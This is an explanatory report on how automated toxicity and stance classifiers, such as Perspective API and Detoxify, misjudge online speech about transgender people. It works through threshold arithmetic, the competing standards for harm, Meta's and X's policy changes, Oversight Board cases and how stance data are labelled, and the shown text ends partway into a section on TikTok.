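# How automated toxicity and stance classifiers misjudge speech about transgender people

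## How automated moderation works and the two ways it errs

Automated content moderation is the use of software to sort online posts and decide, alone or with human moderators, what happens to them. It began with spam filters and lists of banned words, but large platforms now rely on machine learning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote in July 2026 that automation had become a permanent part of how platforms govern speech.

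This report covers two kinds of program that classify speech about transgender people (people whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth). A toxicity classifier scores how likely readers are to find a text rude, abusive or hateful. A stance classifier predicts whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target, in this case transgender people or their rights.

Automated moderation makes two kinds of mistakes. It can act against a post that the rules allow, which is called over-moderation or a false positive, or leave up a post that the rules forbid, which is called under-moderation or a false negative. In speech about transgender people, false positives often affect posts that transgender and queer people wrote themselves, while the typical false negative is a hostile post with no insult in it.

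### One post, from the rule to the result

*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes matching, which compares an upload with a database of known items such as terrorist videos, from prediction, which sorts new material into categories. Ordinary conversation is almost always new material, so moderating it requires prediction.

In an invented example, a transgender woman writes under a friend's new photo, "Look at this queer disaster. I hate her, she's gorgeous." What happens to her comment depends on choices other people made long before she wrote it.

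Automated moderation starts with a definition of harm that people have written. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, used interviews and published documentation to trace Perspective from its design to its use. They found that Jigsaw had crowd workers rate comments, without the surrounding conversation, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten people rated each comment, and its label was the proportion who called it toxic, so six out of ten gave a label of 0.6.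 Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the instructions to raters did not quite match Jigsaw's public definition. The definition requires a comment to be rude and also likely to make people leave, but raters could call a comment toxic on either ground alone.

A model learns from these labels which words and combinations of words tend to go with high ratings. Perspective's earliest version ignored word order. Later versions represented each word by the words that usually appear near it, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a single multilingual model that works from characters instead of whole words. Every version receives only the text, without the friendship, the photo and the writer's own identity that make the example harmless.

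The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means that a reader would very likely perceive the comment as toxic. As Rieder and Skop note, it does not measure severity. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that the score has any stable real-world meaning, because Jigsaw normalised its scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a proportion found in hardly any real forum.

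A site turns this number into a decision by setting a threshold, the score above which a post is flagged. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, warns the writer and rejects any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8, unless the site picks another figure. Suppose the photo comment scores 0.84. A site with that default rejects it. A forum that uses the Discourse plug-in with a threshold below 0.84 sends it to a moderator, and a site with a threshold of 0.9 publishes it without flagging it. Jigsaw left this choice to its customers but, according to Rieder and Skop, advised them against moderating with no human involved.

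Big platforms use a similar process. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Meta uses the reviewers' decisions for further training. Scores can also determine the order of review. Gorwa and colleagues report that, under Facebook's terrorism rules, higher-scoring posts reached reviewers sooner.

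Platforms can also restrict posts and accounts in ways less visible than removal. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges them to give users reasons for restrictions that include demotion, reduced visibility, suspended payments and the loss of an account, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. EFF lists the repeated misclassification of LGBTQ+ content as "adult or explicit material" among the failures of automated moderation, which matters because platforms can also put posts behind an age limit. How often people check these decisions varies. Meta (2023) said that most of its removals happened automatically, and language models have since taken over half of its human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

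### Tone, attack and position

Toxicity, hate speech and stance are different properties, though people use "toxic", "hateful" and "anti-trans" almost interchangeably. Software built to detect one will do badly at the others. Toxicity is mostly about tone. Hate speech is an attack on people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or gender identity. Stance is a position on a question, which someone can express kindly or viciously. The invented posts below show how much the three can differ. Each judgement is a plausible human reading, not a classifier's output.

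| Post | Tone | Attack on a protected group? | Stance on transgender people or their rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wish them well, but transgender people are a danger to children." | Polite | Yes, under many rules | Against |
| "Happy birthday, you ridiculous old cow. Best trans sister anyone could have." | Rude | No | For |
| "Anyone who votes against trans healthcare is a selfish idiot." | Rude | No, since voters are not usually a protected group | For |
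| "Women's prisons should house people by their sex at birth." | Polite | Disputed | Against |

A filter for tone would pass the first post and stop the second. The filter would be working correctly, but it is the wrong tool if the aim is to protect transgender people. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and repeatedly found that researchers asked about hate speech or political incivility, measured toxicity instead, and did not mention the difference.

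Polite hostility can count as toxic under Jigsaw's definition, since a transgender reader might well leave a discussion after the first post, though another reader might stay and applaud. Hartmann and colleagues object that the definition treats a reaction that differs between readers as a fixed property of the text. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on their feeds when toxic posts were hidden, which is some evidence against the idea that toxicity drives people away.

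### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts about transgender people, 1,000 are harmful by some agreed standard and 9,000 are not. A platform tests its classifier on them at two thresholds. At the high threshold, the classifier flags 500 harmful posts and 450 harmless ones. At the low threshold, it flags 900 harmful posts and 2,700 harmless ones.

| Measure | How to compute it | High threshold | Low threshold |
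|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | harmful posts flagged ÷ all posts flagged | 500 ÷ 950 = 53% | 900 ÷ 3,600 = 25% |
| Recall | harmful posts flagged ÷ all harmful posts | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| False positive rate | harmless posts flagged ÷ all harmless posts | 450 ÷ 9,000 = 5% | 2,700 ÷ 9,000 = 30% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Neither threshold works well. The high threshold leaves half the harmful posts up, and nearly half of its flags are mistakes. The low threshold catches almost all the harmful posts, but three-quarters of its flags are against people who did nothing wrong.

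Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. Any post that scores above the high threshold also scores above the low one, so lowering the threshold can only add flags. Because the scores of harmful and harmless posts overlap, some of the added flags fall on each group. In this case, the lower threshold catches 400 more harmful posts but also flags 2,250 more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the platform needs a classifier that more often scores harmful posts above harmless ones.

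In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything. He said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to the transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025).

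The high threshold has the better F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) here, but the choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful post is exactly as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the high threshold is clearly better, because it makes 950 errors rather than 2,800. The low threshold misses 400 fewer harmful posts but wrongly flags 2,250 more harmless ones, so it is better only if a missed post is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a wrongly flagged one. Reasonable people will disagree about that ratio, and it probably should differ between a death threat and a sneer.

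Precision also depends on how common harm is in the sample. If the same classifier, at the same high threshold, is tested on 10,000 posts of which half are harmful, it flags 2,500 harmful posts and 250 harmless ones. Its precision rises from 53% to 91%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Researchers often build test sets with far more abuse than a normal feed contains, so a precision figure from such a set can greatly overstate the tool's precision on a normal feed.

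Sometimes a classifier's scores match the moderation standard so poorly that changing the threshold hardly helps. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33.

### Errors by whose standard?

These calculations all depend on an agreed standard for what counts as harmful. There is no such standard for speech about transgender people, and people disagree even about some of the basic vocabulary.

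Misgendering is referring to a transgender person by a gender the person does not use, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Deadnaming is using a name the person has given up. Either can be accidental or deliberate. Gender-critical people hold that sex is fixed and should take priority over gender identity in some laws and policies. Opponents often call feminists with this view TERFs (trans-exclusionary radical feminists), a label many of those feminists consider an insult. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether deliberate misgendering is abuse or a statement about sex that people should be free to make.

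The choice of standard changes the error count even when the software stays the same. In the high-threshold example, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 harmful posts misgender someone in polite language and break no other rule, and that the classifier flags 50 of those. Under a standard that permits misgendering, all 300 count as harmless, which leaves 700 harmful posts, 450 of them flagged. Recall rises from 50% to 64% and precision drops from 53% to 47%, even though the classifier has flagged exactly the same posts, so an error rate means very little unless the standard is also given.

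Real standards differ in this way, both over time and between products. Meta's announcement in January 2025 also dropped some of its restrictions on speech about gender identity, so a filter trained on the older rules would then misjudge posts it had previously judged correctly. In the wording that Chance and Chang (2026) quote in *Policy Over Purpose*, OpenAI's moderation service looks for content that expresses, incites or promotes hate on grounds such as gender and sexual orientation, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 looks for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". A contemptuous joke could easily meet one definition and not the other.

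An identity term, such as "transgender" or "gay", names a group without insulting it. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use without contempt, often to show pride or closeness. As Chance and Chang explain, reclaiming a slur does not remove its power to hurt. The same word can be affectionate from a member of the group (the in-group) and abusive from someone outside it (the out-group). A score computed from the text alone cannot reflect that difference unless the text contains clues to it.

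### Perspective API and Detoxify

Perspective is one of two tools that recur throughout the research on this subject. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and offered it free, eventually in 18 languages. It scores text for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. The identity attack score is its closest measure of hate speech. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb built Perspective into their systems, and Rieder and Skop also list the comment service Disqus and the Spanish newspaper El País as users. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

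Jigsaw will end its Perspective API service after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites weaker demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers customers no help in moving to another. Platforms are turning instead to language models, including guard models, which are trained to judge whether text breaks a list of safety rules.

The closure makes older findings harder to check. Checking them was already difficult because, as Hartmann and colleagues report, Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Each study of Perspective therefore describes the model as it was when the study was run. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers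 have at least one fixed reference.

These severe critics of Perspective concede that its flaws are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Perspective did very poorly in tests on real-world hate speech, but it still beat the classifiers that academics had built.

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Laura Hanu built it at Unitary, a content moderation company, and anyone can download and run it, so researchers can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Its three models learned from data that Jigsaw released for public competitions in 2018, 2019 and 2020, with labels based on much the same idea of toxicity, so it does not provide an independent check. Unitary warns in the model card, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent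 of the author", even when the writer is joking about themselves.

That card describes the version meant to reduce bias against comments that merely mention a group. For training and evaluation, the developers kept only identities that appeared more than 500 times in the test data. Nine qualified, including Christian, Muslim, Black, female, and "homosexual, gay or lesbian". Transgender did not, so the model's published bias score does not cover transgender people.

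## What counts as a harmful stance: the competing accounts

People use at least four standards to decide which posts about transgender people a classifier ought to flag. One is transgender people's own judgement of what is harmful. Gender-critical and free-speech campaigners treat much of the same speech as political opinion. Human rights law has a high threshold, close to incitement. The platforms also have their own written rules, which have changed a good deal since 2018.

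### Harm as transgender people judge it

Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025) published a detailed version of this standard in *TIDEs*. Their codebook, or set of labelling instructions, was for transgender and nonbinary people who sorted posts into transphobic and not transphobic. The researchers started it with a few basic examples, such as misgendering and calling transgender people mentally ill. They told the labellers that the list was incomplete and asked them to add to it and use their own judgement.

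Much of the codebook covers predictable categories, including wishing harm on transgender people, linking them with crime or demons, deadnaming them, mocking their pronouns and speculating about their surgery. It also covers dogwhistles, which are phrases that sound innocent to outsiders but carry a hostile meaning to insiders. Examples are "41%", a joke about a statistic on transgender suicide, and the question "What is a woman?"

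Other entries cover ordinary politics. Labellers were to look for "concerns" about transition, concerns about medical treatment for transgender children, worries about "gender ideology", and positive reactions to anti-trans laws or news. A headline about a crime counts if it implies that the suspect did it because of being transgender, but a neutral headline about a transgender athlete going to the Olympics does not.

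Some entries depend on what the writer meant. "Sex is real" counts when it is code for "only sex matters", which a labeller has to infer. One writer posted that "males" are biologically incapable of love or empathy. The post never mentions transgender people, but the labellers agreed to call it transphobic because its view of biology leaves little room for transgender identity, even if the target was men in general. In another case, a commenter wondered why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One labeller thought the commenter was misgendering a transgender woman, and another thought the commenter was defending a transgender man. They settled on transphobic because either way the commenter was guessing at someone's gender from their looks.

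GLAAD, a US LGBTQ media advocacy organisation, asks platforms for a narrower rule that bans deliberate misgendering and deadnaming aimed at a particular target. GLAAD (2024) argues that such speech attacks both a person's identity and the idea that anybody has a gender identity at all. It draws a comparison with race, where hate speech rules let people discuss racial issues but not question whether a racial group is legitimate. It also compares misgendering to Holocaust denial, describing both as hostility presented as contrarian opinion to get past the rules.

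An obvious complaint about the codebook is that it is too broad. Somebody who welcomes a new law on school sports gets the same label as somebody who wishes transgender people dead, so a classifier trained on these labels will detect political opposition as well as hatred. Lameiro and colleagues built their classifier mainly for people who want to control what they see, and they say it needs more work before anyone uses it to remove or hide posts. That partly answers the complaint, because a person can reasonably mute opinions that no platform should ban. But the defence fails if a researcher uses the same labels to estimate how much hate speech a platform leaves up.

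Transgender people do not all agree on where harm begins either. The labellers, all transgender or nonbinary, at first disagreed on 543 of the 3,479 posts (about 16%) and had to talk them through.

### Claims about sex as political opinion

On the gender-critical account, calling a transgender woman "he" is accurate, and a rule against it makes people speak as if they held a belief they reject. Arguments about sport, prisons and medicine often depend on whether sex or gender identity should decide who counts as a woman. Moderators who forbid one side to state its premise have more or less settled the argument for the other side.

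Members of the public put this case to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, when the Board asked for comments on two videos in 2024. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2024), a self-described centre-left feminist from Texas asked Meta to protect "the right to name and identify biological sex" and the right to campaign for women's single-sex spaces and sports. Another American wrote there that free speech means nobody should have to use particular language against their will. Conservative campaigners make similar demands. Independent Women (2025), a US group that lobbied Meta on the subject, describes the existence of two sexes as "biological truth".

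A British employment case gave gender-critical belief legal protection. Maya Forstater, a researcher, lost her work at a think tank after she posted on Twitter that people cannot change sex. To be protected under the Equality Act, a belief must be "worthy of respect in a democratic society", and in 2019 an employment tribunal ruled that hers was not. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that ruling in *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021). It held that only a belief akin to Nazism or totalitarianism would fail the test, and that gender-critical belief was not close to that. The judge added that the ruling did not allow people to misgender transgender colleagues "with impunity", since conduct can be harassment even when the belief behind it is protected. The case concerned employment, so it does not settle what Facebook or X should host.

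That distinction between belief and conduct is also the basis of the best objection to the gender-critical account. A person can argue any position on women's sport without calling a named schoolgirl a boy. GLAAD makes the same point about immigration, which is a newsworthy topic but does not justify xenophobic abuse. A gender-critical speaker might reply that the complaint is sometimes about one particular sporting event and rests entirely on the winner's sex. This reply has some force when applied to a public competition, but much less when applied to a stranger in a bathroom.

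### Incitement, threats and harassment

The narrowest account comes from human rights law, mainly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. As the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) explains, Article 19 protects even offensive expression. A state may restrict speech only through clear rules, for a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and by the least intrusive means that will work. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

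To decide whether a statement amounts to incitement, the Board uses a six-part test from the UN's Rabat Plan of Action. It considers the political and social context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how likely and imminent the harm is. Much offensive speech does not count as incitement under this test. The UN's free-speech rapporteur, whom the Board quotes, says the treaty's ban does not cover "declarations of prejudice against protected groups".

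A classifier that processes only the text can assess one of those six factors, content and form, reasonably well, and it might guess at intent. It can't assess the speaker's influence, the post's reach or the current level of violence against transgender people, because these are facts outside the post.

These treaties bind governments, and Meta applies them voluntarily. Critics of the narrow account can therefore ask why a company should host everything that a state may not punish. They can also point out that a thousand posts may together make a place unbearable for transgender people even if no single one incites anybody. Defenders answer that social media companies now have so much influence over public debate that they should face the same questions as governments. They can add that removal is only one option. The Board's majority suggested that Meta could take intolerant posts out of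 recommendations or limit how people share them.

### The platforms' written rules

Meta rewrote and renamed its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025, according to Poynter (2025) and others. The change log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* keeps the older wording, so readers can compare the two versions clause by clause.

| Subject | Before 7 January 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Denying that a protected group exists | Banned, in the most serious tier | No such rule |
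| Calling transgender or nonbinary people "it" | Listed as dehumanising | Not listed |
| Calling members of a protected group mentally ill | Banned | Banned, except "when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Calls to exclude people from a space by sex or gender | Banned, except for health and support groups | Exception widened to restrooms, sports and specific schools |
| Slurs | Banned, except in self-reference or similar uses with clear intent | The same |

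Meta still treats gender identity as a protected characteristic and still bans calling transgender people as a group sexual predators. It has dropped phrases such as "I hate" and "I don't respect" from its list of banned expressions, but the policy's introduction still includes "expressions of contempt" in what Meta removes. A developer would therefore have trouble deciding whether a classifier should flag those phrases.

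Meta's public policy text never contained the whole rule. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's internal guidance already let users call for excluding transgender people from sports, so the January change published an exception that moderators were already applying. The guidance allowed calls to exclude transgender people from bathrooms only if a case reached a specialist team, so the January change also altered how ordinary reviewers handle those calls.

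Meta's rule on misgendering is in a different document, the Bullying and Harassment policy, which did not change in January. It bans "claims about gender identity", which Meta says include misgendering. But private adults get this protection only if they report the post themselves. Private minors do not have to report it themselves, and public figures are not protected unless they are minors who became famous involuntarily. In its *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026), GLAAD asks Meta to replace this rule with an explicit ban on targeted misgendering and deadnaming.

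Twitter banned "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals" in 2018. It removed that clause in April 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, about six months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Metro Weekly, Musk was responding to users who had complained about bans for anti-transgender posts.

Early in 2024 the company, by then called X, brought back a weaker rule under which it would make such posts less visible. Within days it added a condition, as Engadget's *X walks back its misgendering policy after right-wing complaints* describes. The clause in X's *Abuse and Harassment* policy now applies only "where required by local laws", and X says it "must always hear from the target" before it acts. X's filing with California's attorney general dates the change to 3 March 2024. In most places, then, X has no rule against misgendering. Tech Policy Press' *X's Updated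 Misgendering and Deadnaming Policy Should Concern All Social Media Users* argues that this leaves LGBTQ users dependent on their local lawmakers for protection.

According to GLAAD's review of the platforms after X's change, TikTok bars misgendering and deadnaming, but YouTube does not protect users against either (Gay City News, *GLAAD report gives most social media platforms 'F' grade*). GLAAD has since complained that YouTube, like Meta, rolled back its hate speech rules (Ortutay, 2025, *Major social media platforms fail to protect LGBTQ users*). In GLAAD's 2026 ratings, TikTok scored 56 out of 100, YouTube 30 and X 29 (The Advocate, 2026). These scores measure how closely a company follows GLAAD's recommendations, including some on privacy, not how accurately its software works.

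A platform's rules are a fragile standard for judging harm. If a post is harmful only because Meta forbids it, then many posts became harmless when Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. The exception that allows users to allege mental illness is particularly hard to defend on principle, because it covers gender and sexual orientation but not race or religion. Meta's stated reason is the amount of "political and religious discourse" on the subject, but there is also a lot of such discourse about religion. Still, moderators and classifiers are supposed to apply Meta's rules, so a test of whether its software does the job Meta gave it has to use those rules as the standard.

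### Two videos before the Oversight Board

In April 2025 the Board decided two cases in which most of these standards conflicted. One concerned a Facebook video in which a woman confronts a transgender woman for using the women's bathroom at a US university. The caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". About 43,000 people saw the video, and nine reported it. The other case concerned an Instagram video of a transgender girl winning a state-level track race. Its caption named her and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The video had about 140,000 views and was reported once.

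Meta left both up. Senior executives Joel Kaplan and Nick Clegg had warned the Board that the cases were unusually sensitive, according to the Washington Post's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate-speech rules* (2025).

The Oversight Board upheld Meta's decisions by a majority. All its members agreed that neither post broke the new hate speech rules, but they split over the old ones. The majority thought that saying somebody "thinks" she is a girl is rude but does not amount to claiming that transgender people do not exist, and that neither post called for anyone to be thrown out of a bathroom or a race. The minority thought both captions dismissed transgender identity as a delusion in order to exclude transgender women and girls from public life.

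Meta told the Board that the bathroom caption would have broken the harassment policy's rule on misgendering if the woman in the video had reported it. She had not, so it stayed up. Because the violation depended on who reported the caption, no program could identify it correctly from the caption alone.

The outcome for the athlete depended on whether she was a public figure by choice. Meta said she was, partly because she had once spoken to a school newspaper. The Board called that insufficient, but the majority agreed with Meta's conclusion because she had chosen to compete at a high level after the press had already taken an interest in her. The minority replied that the press was interested because she was transgender, which she had not chosen. The post would have broken the rule if she were an involuntary public figure. Meta had initially classed her as one, according to the Board's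 case summary as GLAAD quoted it in September 2024.

Both sides then applied the Rabat test and reached opposite conclusions. They agreed that the account behind the posts was influential and known for hostility to transgender people. The majority noted that the account's owner held no formal authority, so followers would not take an opinion as an order. They also found no call for violence or discrimination, even an implied one. The minority pointed to the account's links with earlier harassment and threats, to hundreds of hateful comments under the posts, and to the old insinuation that transgender women use women's bathrooms to assault people. They argued that Meta would act too late if it waited for violence to be truly imminent. The panel of experts could not agree on how this narrow legal standard applied to two short videos, although it may look like the most objective of the four.

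Some members of the majority said Meta could ban misgendering, provided it wrote the rule clearly and enforced it fairly. In their view, human rights law permits such a ban but does not require it.

Independent Women called the ruling "a major win". GLAAD objected that the Board had acknowledged the misgendering and then filed it under public debate.

The Board also made four recommendations. It asked Meta to study and reduce the effects of the January changes on LGBTQ people, to drop the word "transgenderism", which suggests that being transgender is an ideology, and to let users nominate someone who could report abuse for them. The last recommendation concerned duplicate reports. When many people report a post, Meta's system may pick one report to represent them all, and the target's own report, the only one that counts under the misgendering rule, can get lost.

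Meta answered all four recommendations with "assessing feasibility" in *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, a page it opened in 2024 and updated in June 2025. It said that clear rules sometimes require words that offend people, and that reporting on someone else's behalf would be technically difficult and open to abuse. It also said that human reviewers look at a post several times before the system starts automatically dismissing duplicate reports. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing the first two recommendations.

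### Five posts, four standards

The table below applies each standard to five invented posts. A few verdicts involve some guesswork. For example, the TIDEs codebook has no entry for opposing transgender women in women's sport, but labellers who count applause for anti-trans laws as transphobic would probably count this too. The last column uses Meta's current rules.

| Post | Transgender people's judgement | Gender-critical account | Human rights law | Meta's rules |
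|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a named private adult, a transgender woman, "he" | Harmful | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless part of harassment or incitement | Violation only if she reports it |
| "Sex cannot change" | Harmful if it means that transgender identity is not real | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "Transgender women should not compete in women's sport" | Probably harmful | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
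| "Transgender people are mentally ill" | Harmful | Acceptable as an opinion about medicine, though some holders would find it cruel | Acceptable | Acceptable since January 2025 |
| A transgender author uses a reclaimed slur about herself | Harmless | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if her intention is clear |

Suppose a test set contains 100 posts of each kind. A classifier that reacts mainly to harsh words flags 30 of the misgendering posts, 10 of the posts about sex, 10 of those about sport, 70 of those about mental illness and 60 of the reclaimed slurs, for a total of 180.

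Scoring the classifier requires two more assumptions. First, 20 of the misgendering posts target a private adult who reported the post, and the classifier flagged 6 of those. Second, ten misgendering posts belong to harassment campaigns serious enough to fail the legal test, and the classifier flagged 3. The gender-critical account shares a row with the law, on the assumption that its holders also oppose harassment. Under the transgender-led standard, all the posts in the first four groups count as harmful.

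| Standard | Harmful posts | Harmful posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people's judgement | 400 | 120 | 67% | 30% |
| Meta's rules before January 2025 | 120 | 76 | 42% | 63% |
| Meta's rules since January 2025 | 20 | 6 | 3% | 30% |
| Human rights law, or the gender-critical account | 10 | 3 | 2% | 30% |

The classifier is fairly precise under the first standard but misses most of the harm, while under the last standard nearly everything it flags is a mistake. Meta's rewrite alone cuts the classifier's precision from 42% to 3%, almost entirely because of the sentence about mental illness.

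The 60 flags on reclaimed slurs are errors in all four rows, so evidence about over-moderation of transgender people's own speech is stronger than most evidence about missed hostility. A critic who considers a "missed" post about sport legitimate opinion can reject the finding that it was missed hostility. It is much harder to find someone who thinks a transgender woman's post should be removed because she joked about herself.

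### Who gets pushed out

Each side says the other's preferred rules drive people off the platforms. Gender-critical users can point to bans such as that of Meghan Murphy, a Canadian feminist writer whom Twitter permanently suspended in November 2018 after she referred to a transgender woman as "him". Twitter had already locked her account over more general posts, one of which asked how transgender women were different from men, according to the California appeals court in *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021). So at least once, Twitter applied a rule about targeting individuals to a general claim about sex. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that the Oversight Board quotes, warns of a wider "chilling effect" on people who keep quiet for fear that moderators will call their views hateful.

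On the other side, Lameiro and colleagues report that some transgender people stay off certain platforms to avoid transphobic posts, citing research by Shelley Craig and colleagues on how young LGBTQ people cope with negative comments. GLAAD cites an Anti-Defamation League survey in which 63% of transgender respondents had experienced online harassment in the previous year, most often on Facebook. The survey predates Meta's relaxation of its rules, so the stricter policy evidently did not prevent much of this harassment. Both claims are probably true of some people, but neither comes with a count of how many people leave or fall silent because of a particular rule.

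The Board's majority also predicted that people whose posts a platform suppresses will move to places full of like-minded users and may become more intolerant there. Reddit's ban of r/GenderCritical, a forum with more than 60,000 members, in June 2020 provides a partial test. Berge and Schmalzer (2025), in *I Took a Deep Breath and Came Out as GC*, followed the users to invite-only sites, private chat servers and a section of the British parenting forum Mumsnet. They are fiercely critical of the gender-critical movement, but they conclude that the ban made its discussions more insular, as the majority predicted, and harder to observe. The ban probably also lost the movement some of its audience, since one replacement site never attracted many users and another, Ovarit, announced that it would close in April 2025. It is harder to tell whether the people who moved became more hostile, because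 Berge and Schmalzer analysed posts from Ovarit and Mumsnet and could not know what the same people would have written if Reddit had let them stay.

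## Who labels the posts, and how stance is predicted

People have to label example posts before software can learn to apply any of these standards. Some projects use crowd workers, some use researchers, and some, like that of Lameiro and colleagues, use transgender and nonbinary labellers. The choice matters because labellers often disagree, especially about stance, where they have to work out what a writer thinks and not just how rude the writer is.

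### From a target to a prediction

A stance project starts with a target, which can be a person, a group, a law or an idea. Researchers write guidelines on what counts as support or opposition, and people use them to label a set of posts. The researchers then train a model on most of those posts and test it on the rest before running it on new posts.

Most projects label stance as favour, against or neutral. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree* (Zhang, 2026) traces this scheme to debate analysis. Researchers have applied it unchanged to social media since SemEval-2016, a competition for language software.

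Many posts don't fit those labels, so guidelines often add steps or options. In *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, labellers first decide whether a comment refers to gender at all. A general insult doesn't count unless it involves gender. They then judge how the comment treats gender, whatever its tone, and may answer "unsure". In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) asked people to label comments as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. They had first tried only "positive" and "not positive", but people agreed less often with those two options.

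Twelve people labelled *TikStance* (2026), a dataset of political conversations on TikTok, after a training session on sarcasm, quotations, emojis and partisan slogans. They were in fixed groups of three, but each person labelled alone. If a group disagreed on a comment, it went through another round of labelling, after which the label with at least two votes was used.

According to *Polarisation Dynamics on Structured Discussion Platforms* (2026), early stance classifiers relied on words and short sequences of words. Most researchers now take a language model already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERT, and train it further on labelled posts. These classifiers still work poorly on platforms or periods they weren't trained on. Neutral posts can also be hard to classify. The best model in *Hope vs. Hate* had an F1 score of 0.84 for positive comments, 0.61 for negative ones and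 0.36 for neutral ones.

### The same comment with a different target

In a hypothetical video, a transgender woman defends a law that bars transgender girls from girls' school sports. A viewer comments, "What a sellout. Trans girls belong on the team."

| Target | Stance of the comment |
|---|---|
| Transgender people | For |
| The sports law | Against |
| The woman in the video | Against |
| Medical care for transgender people | Neutral, since the comment doesn't mention it |

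All four labels are correct. But if a researcher trains a classifier on attitudes toward the person in the video and then reports its output as "anti-trans comments", they will count this supporter of transgender girls as an opponent.

A single target can also combine several questions. Zhang's example is someone who accepts climate science but opposes carbon taxes. Similarly, a person might support adults' right to transition but oppose transgender women competing in women's sport. If the target is "transgender rights", two labellers who both understand a comment expressing these views may disagree about which view should carry more weight. Zhang calls this the projection problem. Narrower targets would reduce it but require more labelling.

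Quotation can reverse the apparent stance. "My uncle says trans people are sick, so he's not coming to my wedding" repeats a hostile claim that its writer rejects. Counter-speech also repeats hostile claims in order to answer them. Sarcasm can disguise either support or hostility. "Yes, the gravest threat to this nation is a fifteen-year-old hurdler" supports the hurdler, while "I identify as an attack helicopter" usually mocks transgender people. Pofcher and colleagues included the helicopter joke in their guidelines as an example of mock support, but their classifier still had trouble with such comments. It labelled "Power and respect to her and all other biologically female athletes" as positive towards LGBTQ+ people.

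People have trouble with sarcasm as well. In *A Context-Aware Dataset for Stance Detection in Bioethical Controversies on Reddit* (2026), irony, sarcasm and exaggeration caused most of the disagreement between labellers. The dataset keeps the structure of each discussion, so a classifier can use the comment that a post replies to. Another approach is to label irony separately. Cignarella, Frenda and colleagues (2024) labelled irony in one part of a collection of Italian posts about LGBTQIA+ people and stance in the other, so we can't tell from the labels how often irony reverses a stance.

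Ruzaitė, Utka and colleagues (2026) built the *Trans-related Online Corpus (TROC)*, which covers only transgender topics and contains about 3,600 comments, roughly a third from YouTube and the rest from Reddit. They labelled 1,264 comments as contra-trans and 1,023 as pro-trans, which leaves about 1,300 with neither label. The corpus has no neutral class, so a classifier trained only on its two labels would have to label every comment pro or contra, even one that takes no stance. The corpus record gives no figure for agreement between annotators. Ruzaitė and colleagues discuss the difficulties of labelling in a companion paper, *Polarisation and Stance-Taking across Platforms*.

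### Stance on TikTok

Leitner, Morstatter and Dorn (2025), in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok*, applied stance labels to video. They used 41 anti-trans and 26 pro-trans hashtags to collect data on 59,860 videos. The anti-trans hashtags were mostly euphemisms and codes, such as "#savewomenssports" and "#ywnbaw" (short for "you will never be a woman"), because TikTok often returns no results for open slurs.

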